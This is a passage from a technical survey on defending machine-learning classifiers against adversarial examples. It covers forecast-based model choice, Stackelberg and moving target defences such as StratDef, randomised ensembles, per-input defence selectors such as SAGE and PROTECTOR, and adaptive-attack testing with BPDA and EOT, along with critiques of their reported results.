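Accuracy on unaltered inputs and running cost can also change the choice. If $q$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $C(d)$ the accuracy on unaltered inputs, and $k(d)$ the running cost converted into percentage points, the operator can maximise

$$V(d)=(1-q)\,C(d)+q\sum_a p_a R(d,a)-k(d).$$

The four models share one network design, so they take the same amount of compute to run. If both attacks are equally likely, the balanced model is 4.4 points better than the stabilised model on attacked images and 2.2 points worse on unaltered ones. The balanced model is the better choice only if attacks make up more than about 33% of inputs. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as one on an unaltered image, this threshold falls to about 5%.

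### How sure the forecast has to be

Suppose the operator has only the specialised and balanced models, and only the $\ell_\infty$ and StAdv attacks are possible. Let $p$ be the probability of the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The specialised model has the higher expected accuracy if

$$41.63p+11.17(1-p)>36.59p+61.55(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $p>50.38/55.42\approx0.91$. The forecast has to favour the $\ell_\infty$ attack by about ten to one because the specialised model gains only 5 points when the forecast is right and loses 50 when it is wrong. With a correct forecast of 95%, the expected gain from specialising is 2.3 points. If the operator believes 95% but the true probability is 50%, the expected loss is 22.7 points.

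The threshold also depends on which other models are available. The stabilised model is more accurate than the specialised one under both attacks and on unaltered images, so no forecast about these two attacks could justify deploying the specialised model for its accuracy. That leaves the stabilised and balanced models, and the stabilised one is better if the probability of the $\ell_\infty$ attack is above about 72%. Finding a better compromise model may therefore help more than improving the forecast.

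### When the attacker responds to the choice

So far the forecast has been independent of the defence, but attackers may change their attack when they learn which model is in use. If the operator deploys the specialised model because the forecast favours $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an attacker who finds out can switch to StAdv.

A Stackelberg game describes this situation. The defender first commits to a policy, and the attacker observes it before choosing the most damaging attack. If the policy is random, the defender sets a probability for each model and draws a model for each input, so the attacker can know the probabilities but not which model was drawn.

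Suppose the defender uses the specialised model with probability $w$ and the balanced model otherwise. The expected accuracy is $36.59+5.04w$ under $\ell_\infty$ and $61.55-50.38w$ under StAdv. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $w\approx0.45$, where both are about 38.9%. The balanced model alone has a worst-case accuracy of 36.59% across these two attacks, so randomising gains 2.3 percentage points against an attacker who has to use one kind of attack throughout.

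If the defender also has the stabilised model, the best policy by these figures is to use it every time. It guarantees 42.08%, and mixing in any of the other models would lower the average under $\ell_\infty$. So the solution of a Stackelberg game can be a single model.

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender faces several types of user, such as legitimate customers and attackers, and knows only how likely each type is. The defender's policy then has to balance accuracy on ordinary inputs against resistance to attack.

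Some defenders may prefer to hide their policy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) analyses a game in which the defender decides, secretly or openly, whether to deploy a defended model, and the attacker decides whether to prepare the attack on a defended or an undefended substitute. It concludes that transparency can conflict with security, because an attacker who knows the defender's choice can prepare the attack on the right substitute. Secrecy is fragile, though, because insiders can leak the policy and attackers can sometimes infer it from the system's answers.

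### StratDef

*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) applies these ideas to malware detection. The system selects a group of models for each expected threat, then draws one to classify each file. Security engineers call this a moving target defence, because it keeps changing its configuration.

The candidates are decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs). Some were trained ordinarily, and others had adversarial training or another defence. Rashid and Such tested every candidate at a range of threat levels. Each level combines a type of attacker with an attack intensity, the share of files that are adversarial. The weak, medium and strong attackers differ in how many evasive files their attacks produce. There are two other types of attacker. One uses a random selection of attack files, and the other uses only files made with changes that work on several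 programs.

The score of a candidate at each threat level is

$$\text{accuracy}+\text{F1}+\text{AUC}-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}.$$

F1 is high only if the model catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. AUC measures how well the model ranks malicious files above harmless ones. One selection method, Best, keeps the five highest-scoring candidates. The other, Variety, keeps the highest scorer from each model family, because models from different families are less likely to share weaknesses.

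Rashid and Such compared three ways of choosing a model at random. Uniform choice gives every selected model the same probability. The ranked heuristic ranks the models from lowest score to highest, starting at 1, and sets each model's probability to its rank divided by the sum of all ranks. With five models, the probabilities are about 7%, 13%, 20%, 27% and 33%.

The third method solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender's payoff against an attacker is 100 minus a score for the number of attack files that get past the model, and the payoff against a legitimate user is the model's accuracy on unaltered files. The attack intensity sets the weight of each payoff.

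Against the strong attacker on Android data, with the Best selection, the solver always chose one adversarially trained random forest when attacks made up at most 20% of files. At 30% and 40%, it split the probability almost equally between that forest and a decision tree. At 50% and above, it gave 98.6% of the probability to a different, adversarially trained decision tree, so StratDef was close to a single fixed model.

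The experiments used 11,120 Android programs from the DREBIN dataset and 39,392 Windows programs from SLEIPNIR, half of them malicious. The attacker had the training data but did not know the models, so it ran 11 attacks on substitute models and submitted the results to StratDef. Attacks on the Windows programs could add features but not remove any, which made these programs easier to defend.

At the highest threat level, where the strong attacker altered every file, the best versions of StratDef correctly classified 52.6% of Android files and 100% of Windows files. On the Android files, a neural network with ordinary training reached 7%, an SVM 2%, and majority voting among StratDef's selected models at most 30%. But single models with heavy adversarial training exceeded 50% on Android and 90% on Windows. Most of StratDef's protection therefore seems to come from adversarially training its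 models rather than from how it chooses between them.

The ranked and game-based methods performed about equally well, and uniform choice did worse. StratDef took about as long as a single model because it runs only one model per file, whereas voting had to run every model.

The main experiments gave the defender an almost perfect forecast, because Rashid and Such used the same sets of attack files to choose the models and to test them. In another experiment, the attacker trained a substitute model on StratDef's predictions and used it to create attack files that had played no part in choosing the models. At most 19% of these files evaded StratDef on Android and fewer than 1% on Windows, so the protection did not depend entirely on choosing and testing the models with the same files.

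### Later attacks on StratDef

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked StratDef and three other moving target defences, and added a third dataset, AndroZoo. Their transfer attack uses substitute models from several families and submits only files that evade at least 75% of them. Its highest evasion rate against any of the defences was 96.3% on DREBIN, 42.3% on SLEIPNIR and 96.1% on AndroZoo. StratDef seemed to resist the attack best overall, and fewer than 1% of attack files evaded it on AndroZoo.

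Their query attack was more successful. It copies features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the detector accepts the file. When the attacker knew which features were most common in harmless programs, the highest evasion rates were between 94% and 100%, depending on the dataset, and fewer than 80 queries were enough against most defences on DREBIN. Rashid and Such conclude that this attack can often evade StratDef too. A good choice of models evidently does not stop an attacker who can keep trying, so they recommend also monitoring for suspicious series of queries.

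MTDeep, another of the defences, also solves a Stackelberg game, but in these experiments its solver always selected a single model, and the defence did poorly. Morphence replaces its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such could estimate that number by submitting the same file repeatedly until the answer changed, which would let an attacker finish an attack before the next replacement. They recommend that the timing of changes not depend only on what users do.

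The comparison also included veto voting, which raises an alarm if any of its models does. It resisted many attacks well, but in the 2022 experiments it raised false alarms on up to 25% of harmless Android files. A table of robust accuracies alone would have made it look like an excellent choice.

### When random choice helps

Choosing a model at random can do better than the weighted averages in the earlier example, because the attacker must submit one input without knowing which model will classify it. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when this helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each of two models. Let $c$ be the share on which the attacker can fool each model separately, but not both with the same altered input.

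If the defender chooses each model half the time, the attacker always succeeds on inputs where one change fools both models. On inputs where a change can fool only one model at a time, the attacker succeeds half the time. The overall success rate is then

$$\eta=\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-c).$$

This is lower than the rate for the better model alone exactly when $c>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. For example, if an attacker can fool one model on 50% of inputs and the other on 55%, and $c$ is 15%, random choice lowers the success rate to 45%. If $c$ is only 4%, the rate is 50.5%, and the defender should use the better model alone. With two models, an unequal split never does better than the best of an even split and each model alone, so the defender needs to compare only those three options.

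When every altered input that fools one model also fools the other, $c$ is zero and random choice cannot help. This is a practical problem because attack inputs often transfer between models. Rashid and Such measured it in 2023 by submitting each successful attack file to StratDef 100 times. Files from the transfer attack evaded StratDef again in an average of 95% of attempts on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. For the query attack on DREBIN, the rate was 100%.

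A rate near 100% could mean that the models share weaknesses or that the policy nearly always selects the same model. Even at a rate of 53%, a file has about a 90% chance of evading StratDef at least once in three independent attempts.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four CIFAR-10 networks in sequence, each on attacks against the random mixture of the earlier ones. Choosing among the four at random gave 52.13% robust accuracy, compared with 48.72% for one adversarially trained network. Four independently trained networks reached 51.43%, so most of the gain did not require training them in sequence. If the four networks were equally robust and no altered input fooled more than one of them, robust accuracy could have been as high as 87%.

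The gain is still useful because random choice takes little computation to run. Averaging the outputs of four networks gave practically the same accuracy, 52.15%, but took four times as much computation per image. The term $k(d)$ in the earlier formula would therefore favour random choice, although the operator still has to train and store all four networks.

Earlier claims for randomisation were too optimistic. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argued that a random mixture could outperform any single model, and proposed a defence with two models. Attackers could fool the second model on every input, so adding it could help only if they could also fool the first model on at least half of all inputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that the defence did not meet this condition. Their earlier paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*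 (2022), also explains that some attack algorithms make such mixtures look more robust than they are because they miss damaging changes to the inputs.

Random choice can also make it harder for an attacker to learn about the defence over time. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studies attackers who falsify measurement data and a defender who keeps changing the system to expose them. Detection rates fell as the attacker collected more observations, but they stayed substantially higher when the defender chose at random among good configurations than when the defender always chose the one with the highest estimated value. Falsifying measurements is different from evading a classifier, so the size of the benefit may differ for classifiers.

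### Where the forecast comes from

A forecast has to identify the possible attacks and estimate how likely each one is. Catalogues help with the first task. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems and includes case studies. It can be used to choose columns for the table, but it does not estimate how often a particular operator should expect each attack.

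Incident records show how often attacks were detected, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose intruders use two attacks 1,000 times each, and the detector catches 90% of one and 30% of the other. The records then show 900 and 300 incidents, so the first attack looks three times as common. The operator can correct this by dividing each count by the detection rate measured in tests, if the tests resemble the real attacks. This correction doesn't work for an attack that always evades the detector, because there are no incidents to count.

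Recent queries to the model are more current evidence, but an operator may need many of them. In the example with a 91% threshold, an operator who has seen only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would need 32 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that such attacks make up more than 91% of the total. For the 72% threshold, ten would be enough. These numbers hold only if the attacks are independent, so 32 queries from one attacker count as little more than a single observation. The operator also can't tell from past queries that attackers are about to change their methods.

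Threat intelligence is information that security teams collect and share about attackers' tools, targets and plans. It may give warning of an attack before the first query arrives. Rashid and Such suggest using it to estimate the threat level for StratDef, but they did not test StratDef with real intelligence. Their results show how StratDef performs when the forecast is right, but not how often a real forecast would be right. Without any information, StratDef prepares for the strongest attacker at the highest intensity.

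A Stackelberg game also requires an estimate of what each attack is worth to the attacker. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) derives these values from public attack databases and relies on system administrators to estimate the cost of switching between configurations. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) considers complete knowledge of the attacker's rewards unrealistic in most cases, so it adapts algorithms for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks an option and learns from the result. On several datasets, this approach matched the best existing methods while using much less information.

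*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) also has the defender learn its policy from experience, and allows for uncertainty about the type of attacker. This learning needs feedback on whether each choice worked, and that feedback can arrive as late as the labels that an accuracy trigger needs.

Even when the payoffs are known, computing the Stackelberg solution can take too long if there are many targets. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy that is much quicker to compute and can at best match the Stackelberg solution's performance. Faster computation does not make up for wrong payoffs, however.

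Operators can check their forecasts by recording the probabilities before each period and comparing them with the attacks that follow. If the attacks they forecast at 95% occur only 70% of the time, a 95% forecast does not justify choosing the specialised model in the earlier example. Until operators have such a record, the worst-case and least-regret rules are safer because they do not use the probabilities.

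## Choosing a defence separately for each input

An operator who relies on a forecast of the attack deploys one model, or one random mixture of models, until the forecast changes. A defence selector instead sends each input to whichever of several defended models seems most likely to classify it correctly. The operator no longer has to predict the attack, but the selector has to choose the right model based on an input that an attacker may have altered.

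Several models can be better than one because hardening a model against one kind of change may leave it open to others. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical problem. *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types* tested 32 attacks of five types on adversarially trained image classifiers and found that resistance to one type sometimes reduced resistance to another. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, generalised PGD to train a single model against several types. However, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, report that such models still fall well short of specialised ones.

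### Building a selector for an intrusion detector

*DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) trained a selector for network intrusion detectors, using nine defences and six attacks. Its successor, *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), used ten defences and nine attacks and added a method for choosing the selector's training examples.

SAGE starts with an undefended neural network and the ten defences. Four use forms of adversarial training, and two change training in other ways, such as by adding random noise to the examples. Two use distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The last two alter each input before classifying it, by reducing its precision or adding noise.

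The researchers then run nine attacks on the dataset's test records, each at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, producing 36 altered copies of the records. Besides FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD, the attacks include the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and two variants, SINI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, designed to transfer better between models. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and ZOO estimates gradients from queries. CaFA, an attack on tabular data, is the only one designed to keep records within the constraints that make them possible.

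Next, Chen and colleagues run all ten defences on the nine copies made at strength 0.1 and label each record with the defence that performs best on it. If an altered intrusion gets past eight defences but is caught by both adversarial training and added noise, its label could be either of those two. They do not give a rule for breaking such ties, so some labels may be arbitrary.

Finally, they train a classifier to predict the label from the record's features. DYNAMITE uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and SAGE uses either XGBoost or a random forest. When a new record arrives, the selector chooses a defence, and only that defence classifies the record. The main test uses the 27 copies at the other three strengths.

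### Choosing which records to label

Labelling a record means running ten defences on it. To reduce this work, SAGE uses active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples whose labels should be most useful. SAGE adapts its algorithm from EOAL, which *Entropic Open-set Active Learning* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2023) introduced for image collections that contain pictures from irrelevant classes.

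A preliminary random forest, trained on a small labelled sample, estimates the probability $p_i(x)$ that defence $i$ is the best of the $K$ defences for record $x$. The algorithm also groups the records into $K$ clusters and calculates $q_i(x)$, the record's degree of membership in cluster $i$, which is higher the closer the record is to the cluster's centre. The memberships add up to 1. The acquisition score is

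$$S(x)=S_c(x)-S_d(x),$$

$$S_c(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p_i(x)),\qquad S_d(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i(x)\,\log_K\frac{1}{q_i(x)}.$$

The closed-set entropy $S_c$ measures doubt about which known defence is best. $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question. It is 1 when the probability of yes is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The distance-based entropy $S_d$ is low when the record is close to one cluster and reaches 1 when the record is equally far from all clusters.

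The table shows four records in an example with three defences. The forest's probabilities are either uncertain (50%, 50% and 10%) or confident (98%, 1% and 1%). Each probability is for a separate yes-or-no question, so the three need not add up to 100%. The cluster memberships are either 90%, 5% and 5%, or equal.

| Record | Forest | Position | $S_c$ | $S_d$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsure | Near one cluster | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
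| B | Unsure | Between clusters | 0.82 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| C | Confident | Near one cluster | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.26 |
| D | Confident | Between clusters | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

SAGE labels the records with the highest scores, so it would start with A, whereas the original EOAL labels those with the lowest scores and would start with D. Safaei and colleagues build their clusters from images of irrelevant classes, so a low score means that an image resembles a known class and no irrelevant one. They choose low-scoring images to avoid labelling irrelevant ones.

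The reversal doesn't fit SAGE's stated aim. Chen and colleagues want to prioritise sparsely represented regions, where unseen attacks may lie, and they read a high $S_d$ as a sign of one. But the formula subtracts $S_d$, so record B ranks below record A.

They nevertheless report that EOAL matched or beat simpler methods of choosing records on most datasets. They also report that labelling 1% of the records could work better than labelling all of them, by up to 3.4 points, though the best share varied from 1% on one dataset to 50% on two others. In these experiments they had already run every defence on every record before selecting any, so the method would save labelling work only when an operator labels new data.

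### How much SAGE improves on a fixed defence

Chen and colleagues measure performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes with equal weight. The table shows averages over the nine attacks, in percent. The best static defence is the one with the highest average in the selector's training data. The hindsight-best choice is the best defence for each record, chosen once all the results are known.

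| Dataset | No defence | Best static defence | SAGE | Hindsight-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.79 | 76.23 | 85.03 | 93.40 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.19 | 59.49 | 61.43 | 83.33 |
| X-IIoTID | 18.01 | 80.25 | 84.85 | 95.85 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.56 | 79.65 | 82.61 | 86.45 |

SAGE improves on the best static defence by 8.80 points on UNSW-NB15 but by only 1.94 on WUSTL-IIoT. The abstract reports an average improvement of 201% over the best existing defences, but that figure comes from WUSTL-IIoT alone. The reported gap of 3.8% to the best choice in hindsight comes only from Edge-IIoTset, where the attacks did the least harm to the undefended model; on WUSTL-IIoT the gap is 21.90 points.

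The 201% is the average of nine relative gains on WUSTL-IIoT, which the table sets out.

| Attack | Best static defence | SAGE | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.13 | 40.47 | +38.34 | +1,800% |
| CaFA | 20.85 | 32.23 | +11.38 | +55% |
| ZOO | 94.81 | 97.50 | +2.69 | +3% |
| Auto-PGD | 65.31 | 66.00 | +0.69 | +1% |
| FGSM | 68.68 | 62.57 | −6.11 | −9% |
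| SINI-FGSM | 67.63 | 61.49 | −6.14 | −9% |
| BIM | 67.17 | 60.85 | −6.32 | −9% |
| PGD | 67.17 | 60.85 | −6.32 | −9% |
| VNI-FGSM | 81.67 | 70.87 | −10.80 | −13% |
| Average | 59.49 | 61.43 | +1.94 | +201% |

The static defence scores only 2.13% under DeepFool, so dividing by its score produces a very large percentage. If it had scored 4.26%, the average relative gain would have been about 95%. The static defence does better than SAGE on five of the nine attacks, and without DeepFool it has the higher average, 66.7% against 64.0%. An operator who doesn't expect DeepFool would be better off with the static defence on this dataset.

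BIM and PGD have identical scores for every method on all four datasets. PGD without a random starting point is the same attack as BIM, so the nine attacks may include only eight distinct ones.

SAGE's results under CaFA are more encouraging, because SAGE beat the static defence on all four datasets, by 2.8 to 15.3 points, and because CaFA's altered records are the most likely to correspond to traffic an intruder could send.

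Chen and colleagues claim that DYNAMITE improves on the best static defence by 65.8%. This figure is also an average of relative gains on WUSTL-IIoT, and it includes a gain of 352% against DeepFool alone. DYNAMITE's average is 8.21 points higher than the static defence's on that dataset and 7.90 points higher on UNSW-NB15.

A simple selector did almost as well as SAGE by finding similar records in the training data and using the defence that worked for them. Its averages were 0.5 to 3.0 points below SAGE's, so most of the benefit on UNSW-NB15 came from choosing a defence for each record rather than from SAGE's particular method of choosing.

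### What the scores measure

The hindsight-best choice can score higher than any selector could in practice. For example, a detector that raises an alarm for every connection and one that never does are both useless, but for any connection one of them is right, so choosing between them in hindsight gives a perfect score. A selector could only match that score if it already knew which connections were malicious. The gap between SAGE and the hindsight-best choice therefore doesn't show how much a better selector could gain. DYNAMITE's hindsight-best choice is more restricted because it uses a single defence for each altered copy of the dataset, so the gaps in the two papers aren't comparable.

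SAGE's score also differs from an ordinary macro-F1. The researchers multiply each defence's macro-F1 by the share of records assigned to it and add the results. Suppose the selector sends 900 harmless and 100 malicious connections to one defence, which misses 50 of the malicious ones and makes no other errors. It sends 100 harmless and 900 malicious connections to another defence, which raises 50 false alarms and makes no other errors. If each defence's macro-F1 is calculated only on the records it received, both are 82%, and so is the weighted score. The ordinary macro-F1 for all 2,000 connections together is 95%. With other divisions of the traffic, the weighted score can be higher than the ordinary macro-F1.

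### Attacks missing from the training data

Chen and colleagues also trained the selector without one, two or three of the nine attacks, then tested it on all nine. The ten defences stayed the same. The table shows the average macro-F1.

| Attacks left out | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT | X-IIoTID | Edge-IIoTset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.03 | 61.43 | 84.85 | 82.61 |
| CaFA | 84.08 | 57.26 | 83.74 | 79.72 |
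| CaFA and Auto-PGD | 83.99 | 61.71 | 83.25 | 77.98 |
| CaFA, Auto-PGD and DeepFool | 79.50 | 57.78 | 80.85 | 81.40 |

These averages are fairly stable even though SAGE failed almost completely against one attack. On WUSTL-IIoT, leaving out DeepFool lowered SAGE's score against it from 36.24% to 0.99%, below the undefended model's 1.41%. Spread over nine attacks, this loss lowers the average by 3.9 points, which accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. An intruder would use DeepFool every time, so the average overstates SAGE's protection.

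On Edge-IIoTset, leaving CaFA out of training lowered SAGE's score against that attack from 70.51% to 31.13%. The best static defence scored 55.20%, though Chen and colleagues had chosen that defence with CaFA among the attacks. A selector can therefore make an unfamiliar attack more dangerous by sending altered records to the wrong defence. SAGE's largest improvement on WUSTL-IIoT also depended on training it on DeepFool.

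Some averages rose when the selector was trained on fewer attacks. Leaving out Auto-PGD as well as CaFA raised the WUSTL-IIoT average by 4.45 points, and leaving out DeepFool too raised the Edge-IIoTset average by 3.42 points. Changes this large suggest that the result depends considerably on the training sample. They were larger than SAGE's advantage over the static defence on both datasets, so an operator should train the selector several times before relying on such an advantage.

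### Why the protection may be weaker in practice

The 36 altered copies contain the same original records, so a record used to train the selector at strength 0.1 can reappear in the test data at strength 0.2. The selector may then partly recognise the record instead of learning which defence suits the attack. A fairer test would keep all copies of a record together, in either the training data or the test data.

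All ten defences were also tested on the same altered copies, so the attacks cannot have targeted each defence separately. Chen and colleagues call most of the attacks white-box, but they can be white-box for at most one of the models. Attack inputs made for one model usually do less damage to another, as Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. The best static defence on two of the four datasets was training on randomly perturbed examples, a method that gave Goodfellow and colleagues almost no protection against FGSM. This also suggests that the attacks were fairly weak against the defended models.

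Neither paper tests an attack on the selector. The results apply to an attacker who doesn't know the selector exists, so they give an upper bound on performance against one who does. An attacker who knows about it could look for a change that sends an intrusion to the weakest of the ten defences, then defeat only that one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a similar danger in a defence that pairs a classifier with a detector, where small adjustments to a successful attack on the classifier may let it fool the detector too.

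### The time needed for each record

Chen and colleagues report that SAGE takes 0.85 to 1.01 milliseconds per record, while running every defence takes 23 to 27 milliseconds. They therefore claim that SAGE is up to 29 times as fast as the hindsight-best choice. But that choice requires knowing the correct answers and could never be used in service, so the useful comparison is with a single static defence.

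The reported time for the static defence is between 2.13 and 2.43 milliseconds, which would make SAGE more than twice as fast. This is surprising, because SAGE has to run a selector and then a defence. It is possible if the selector usually picks very fast defences, or if SAGE's reported time covers only the selection. In the second case, adding a defence of average speed would bring the total to about 3 milliseconds, which is roughly eight times as fast as running all ten defences. The operator also has to store all ten and keep them up to date.

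### Identifying the type of attack first

SAGE learns directly which defence works on each record. PROTECTOR, an image classifier built by Maini and colleagues, instead predicts the type of attack and then uses a model trained against that type. It distinguishes between attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean size of the overall change ($\ell_2$) and the sum of the absolute pixel changes ($\ell_1$).

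This makes the selector's training labels easier to obtain, because the researchers know which attack altered each training image and don't have to run every model on it. But the model trained for a type of attack is not always the best one against it. In the earlier comparison of four CIFAR-10 models, the stabilised model was slightly better under the $\ell_\infty$ attack than the model trained only on that attack. Labels based on performance, like SAGE's, can account for this.

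Maini and colleagues showed in a simplified problem that the types of change produce different distributions of altered images, which makes it possible to tell the types apart. They also argue that the attacker faces a trade-off. If the $\ell_1$ specialist is weak against $\ell_\infty$ changes, the attacker can exploit this only with an $\ell_\infty$ change that the first stage misclassifies as an $\ell_1$ change. But the more closely the change resembles an $\ell_1$ change, the less it may exploit the specialist's weakness.

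On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR did more than 5% better than earlier defences based on adversarial training when the attacker could use all three types. Its gains were also large when the tests included attacks that bend images or change their colours. Maini and colleagues also analyse an attacker who tries to mislead the first stage, which the experiments with SAGE did not consider. However, their proof concerns a simplified problem, so real attackers may not face the same difficulty.

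Other researchers have tried to identify the specific attack algorithm. DeClaW, described in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (2021), collects statistics from a layer inside an existing classifier. A second network uses them to label the input as clean or as produced by a particular attack, such as PGD or DeepFool, though some attacks are hard to tell apart reliably. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) notes that identifying the attack may require the change the attack made, but a defender may have only the altered image.

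Routing often doesn't require identifying the exact attack. If PGD and BIM inputs both go to the same model, confusing the two attacks makes no difference. The router only has to distinguish between inputs that need different models, including altered and unaltered inputs. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) combines specialist models for different types of change with an ordinary model for clean images. The ordinary model would probably give a wrong answer for an attacked image, since it has no training against attacks.

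*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) argues that detecting altered images reliably is itself difficult, and that weak standards for testing detectors make it hard to judge whether their reported results are credible. An operator should therefore be cautious about a routing system whose protection depends on a highly accurate first stage.

### The cost of routing errors

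Let $P(d\mid a)$ be the probability that the selector sends an input altered by attack $a$ to defence $d$. With the earlier notation, where $p_a$ is the probability of the attack and $R(d,a)$ the defence's robust accuracy against it, the system's overall robust accuracy is

$$\sum_a p_a\sum_d P(d\mid a)\,R(d,a).$$

This assumes that routing errors are no more common on images that the chosen model would misclassify.

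Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attack and the spatial attack StAdv are equally likely, and the operator sends $\ell_\infty$ images to the stabilised model from the earlier comparison and StAdv images to the balanced one. With perfect routing, robust accuracy is $(42.08+61.55)/2\approx51.8\%$. The balanced model alone reaches 49.1%, so even a perfect selector gains only 2.7 points.

Sending an $\ell_\infty$ image to the balanced model lowers the expected accuracy on that image by 5.49 points, and sending a StAdv image to the stabilised model lowers it by 14.22 points. If both errors are equally common, overall accuracy falls by about one point for every 10% of images misrouted, and the selector is more accurate than the balanced model alone as long as it misroutes fewer than about 28% of images.

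The limit is much lower if the operator replaces the stabilised model with the one trained only on the $\ell_\infty$ attack, because that model has little resistance to StAdv. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for both pairs.

| Images misrouted | Stabilised and balanced | Specialised and balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| 5% | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| 10% | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 49.8 | 46.0 |
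| 30% | 48.9 | 43.3 |

With the specialised model, routing stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 9%. The two pairs do almost equally well when routing is perfect, so an operator who tested only with correctly routed images would miss the difference. Models for a routing system should therefore resist attacks outside their speciality reasonably well.

These calculations assume that routing errors happen by chance. If an attacker could make the selector route every StAdv image to the specialised model without weakening the attack, the system's robust accuracy against StAdv would be 11.17%, even if the selector almost never misrouted ordinary attack images.

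## Testing a defence that changes in response to its input

A selector that does well on ordinary attack inputs may still fail when the attacker knows how it chooses a defence. A realistic test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed to defeat the selector and its defences together. The same applies to defences that clean each input before classifying it, adjust the model to the input, or add random noise. These can stop a standard attack from working without making the system harder to fool. When this happens because the defence hides useful gradients, researchers call it gradient masking.

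### Why standard attacks fail

Suppose the intrusion detector now has three models and a selector that looks only at the connection's duration, $x_2$.

| Model | Score | Duration for which the selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2x_1-x_2-0.5$ | From 0.3 to just under 0.55 |
| B | $2x_1+x_2-1.4$ | 0.55 or more |
| C | $2x_1-0.9$ | Under 0.3 |

The malicious connection $(0.7,\,0.4)$ goes to model A, which scores it 0.5 and raises an alarm. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM uses A's gradient to move the connection to $(0.5,\,0.6)$. The selector sends this longer connection to model B, which scores it 0.2 and also raises an alarm, so the test counts the attack as a failure. But an attacker who stops at a duration of 0.54 stays with model A, scores $-0.04$ and gets through. A's gradient contains no information about the selector, which switches abruptly from A to B when the duration reaches 0.55.

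Purifiers are difficult to attack for another reason. A purifier alters the input, often in many small steps, to remove the attacker's change, then passes the result to a classifier. The attacker has to compute a gradient back through every step. Croce, Gowal and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that some steps may not be differentiable, and that over many steps the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. If the defence also adds random noise, each run gives a different gradient, and a change that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next.

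In all these cases the search finds no damaging input and the tester records a correct classification, which can be misleading. For example, Croce and colleagues examined a defence from Alfarra's research group that adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. The adjustment doesn't change that answer, so any image that fooled the original classifier still fools the defended one. The group nevertheless reported 79.2% robust accuracy. RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, reduced this to 66.6%, the same as the original classifier's.

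### Attacking the whole system

If a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the tester can run the real defence forwards and use a simple approximation of that step to compute the gradient. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and the usual approximation treats the step as if it left its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is accurate for blurring and JPEG compression because they change an image only a little. BPDA is much less effective against purifiers that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, because these purifiers change even unaltered images considerably.

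For a defence with random components, the tester averages the gradient over $H$ runs:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_h(x)),y\big).$$

Here $T_h(x)$ is the purifier's output on run $h$, and $f$ is the classifier. Averaging the gradient over several runs is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Using 20 runs reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5, but each step of the attack then takes 20 times as much computation. The tester can also fix the random seed to see how much of the apparent protection comes from randomness.

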